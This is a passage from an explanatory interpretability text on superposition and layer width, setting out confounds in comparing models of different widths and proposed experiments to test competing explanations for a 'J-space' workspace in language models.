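In a toy model, researchers can widen a layer while keeping the same features. A wider language model may instead use the extra capacity to learn rarer facts and finer distinctions. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that this is why superposition persists in large models, since their training text contains very many useful concepts.

Suppose that doubling the width, m, from 4,096 to 8,192 also doubles the number of stored features from 40,000 to 80,000 and the number active at once, k, from 100 to 200. Both models then have about ten features per dimension, and the typical interference on one reading, about √(k/m), is 0.16 in both, so features are no easier to read in the wider model. Finding no reduction in crowding would therefore not show that width was irrelevant.

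If a crowded layer's width m and its number of features both doubled, the average squared overlap between features would fall by half, because it is close to 1/m in such layers. Measuring only overlap would therefore suggest that the wider model was less crowded, even though interference and the number of features per dimension had not changed.

Width also affects how a network trains. With Adam, each weight typically changes by about the learning rate at each step. If the learning rate is 0.001 and the inputs are about 1 in size, a coordinated change in 100 weights can alter a neuron's total input by about 0.1, while the same change in 10,000 weights can alter it by about 10. A learning rate that suits a narrow layer could be far too large for a wide one, so researchers should tune it separately for each width.

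Networks of different widths may also be at different stages of learning after the same number of training steps. Bereska and colleagues found that the effective number of features fell sharply when a network moved from memorising its training examples to a general solution, although its width stayed the same. If a wider network made that change sooner, a researcher who compared the networks at a single step could mistake a difference in progress for an effect of capacity.

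Each of the available remedies controls part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it controls | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the same labelled features at every width | Changes in which features researchers count | Unlabelled features may still crowd them |
| Compare models at the same loss | Overall performance | The models may have learned different features |
| Keep the number of nonzero weights fixed | Parameters | Connections between neurons |
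| Change the width of one layer only | Capacity elsewhere in the network | The network may compensate in other layers |
| Widen a trained model and continue training | Initialisation and earlier training | The old arrangement may persist out of inertia |

Comparing models at the same loss usually means stopping the wider one earlier, so researchers should also compare them after the same amount of training. If both comparisons show less interference among the same features in the wider model, neither training time nor overall performance is likely to explain the difference.

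Researchers can widen a trained model without changing its outputs at first, then train it and an unwidened copy on the same data. If the specialised structure weakens only in the widened model, the cause must be the added capacity or the new weights themselves. If it persists in the widened model, the result is less clear, because gradient descent can have trouble leaving an arrangement even when a better one exists. Training new models from scratch at both widths would help settle that case.

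### Separating the explanations for the J-space

It is harder to test whether a capacity limit causes the J-space, because a shortage of dimensions and a limit on simultaneous items are different constraints, and a common format would be useful without either. The predictions in this table are also inferences, and they assume that researchers can change the width of the residual stream while keeping the model's data, depth and loss similar.

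| Change | Too few dimensions | Limit on simultaneous items | Benefit of a common format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the residual stream | More items fit, and the J-space becomes less distinct from other representations | Same number of items | J-space remains |
| Make a task need more items at once | Accuracy breaks down later in wider models | Accuracy breaks down at a similar number in every model | No particular breaking point |
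| Make more components use the same result | Little change | Little change | The result is more likely to appear in the J-space |

For a linear readout with a good cutoff, the number of active features a layer can support grows roughly in proportion to its width. If a shortage of dimensions limits the J-space to 25 items, doubling the width should therefore allow about 50. If the limit comes from attention heads or another mechanism that selects items, the number could stay near 25 at any width.

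Testing whether a capacity limit is the cause requires a task that makes the model use many items at one position. For example, a prompt could list n conditions about an animal, such as whether it lays eggs or lives in Africa, and name the animal only at the end. The model would then have to state immediately how many conditions the animal meets. It could not work out the answers while reading the conditions, because they come before the animal is named.

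Accuracy would fall as the number of conditions, n, grew even if there were no capacity limit. If the model judges each condition correctly 98% of the time, it gets all 12 right with probability 0.98¹², or about 78%. If it can judge only six at that rate, it has to guess how many of the other six are true. When each is equally likely to be true or false, the best guess is three, which is right 31% of the time, and overall accuracy falls to about 28%. A limit would therefore lower accuracy well below the level expected from errors on single conditions.

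The model might fail because it cannot count to 12 quickly, so researchers should also give it the 12 answers and ask only for the total. They would need to check with the J-lens that the individual answers appear in the J-space, and swap some of them to see whether the total changes. If the model handles the conditions outside the J-space, the task doesn't measure the J-space's capacity.

Most reported facts about the J-space fit all three explanations. These facts include its 25 or so active vectors, its small share of the variance, and the interference between a calculation and another concept.

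An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* illustrates how much the workspace's contents depend on the task. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked only to continue the passage, it produced "unacceptable", and no part-of-speech label appeared in the J-lens readout. When it was asked to name the part of speech, such labels appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model clearly could hold the label at those positions in both cases, so the label's absence from the first readout does not indicate a lack of room.

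Comparing models of different sizes has not separated the explanations either. When Claude models were told to think about a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept tended to appear in the J-lens more often in larger models. Greater width could explain this, but larger models may also follow instructions better or have been trained differently. The experiment also measured how reliably a requested concept appeared, not how many concepts a model can use together, which is what the capacity explanations predict.

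Swapping one country for another in the J-space changed several different answers, which is the clearest evidence for a common format. This does not show why training produced the shared representation, because a model with too few dimensions would also benefit from reusing its directions.

Researchers also need to separate cause from effect, because a common format could itself limit the number of simultaneous items. They could train small transformers on two versions of a task that needs only one intermediate result at a time. Many later computations would use each result in the first version, and only one would in the second. If something like the J-space formed only in the first version, even in a wide model, a common format would be enough to explain it, without a shortage of dimensions or a limit on simultaneous items.
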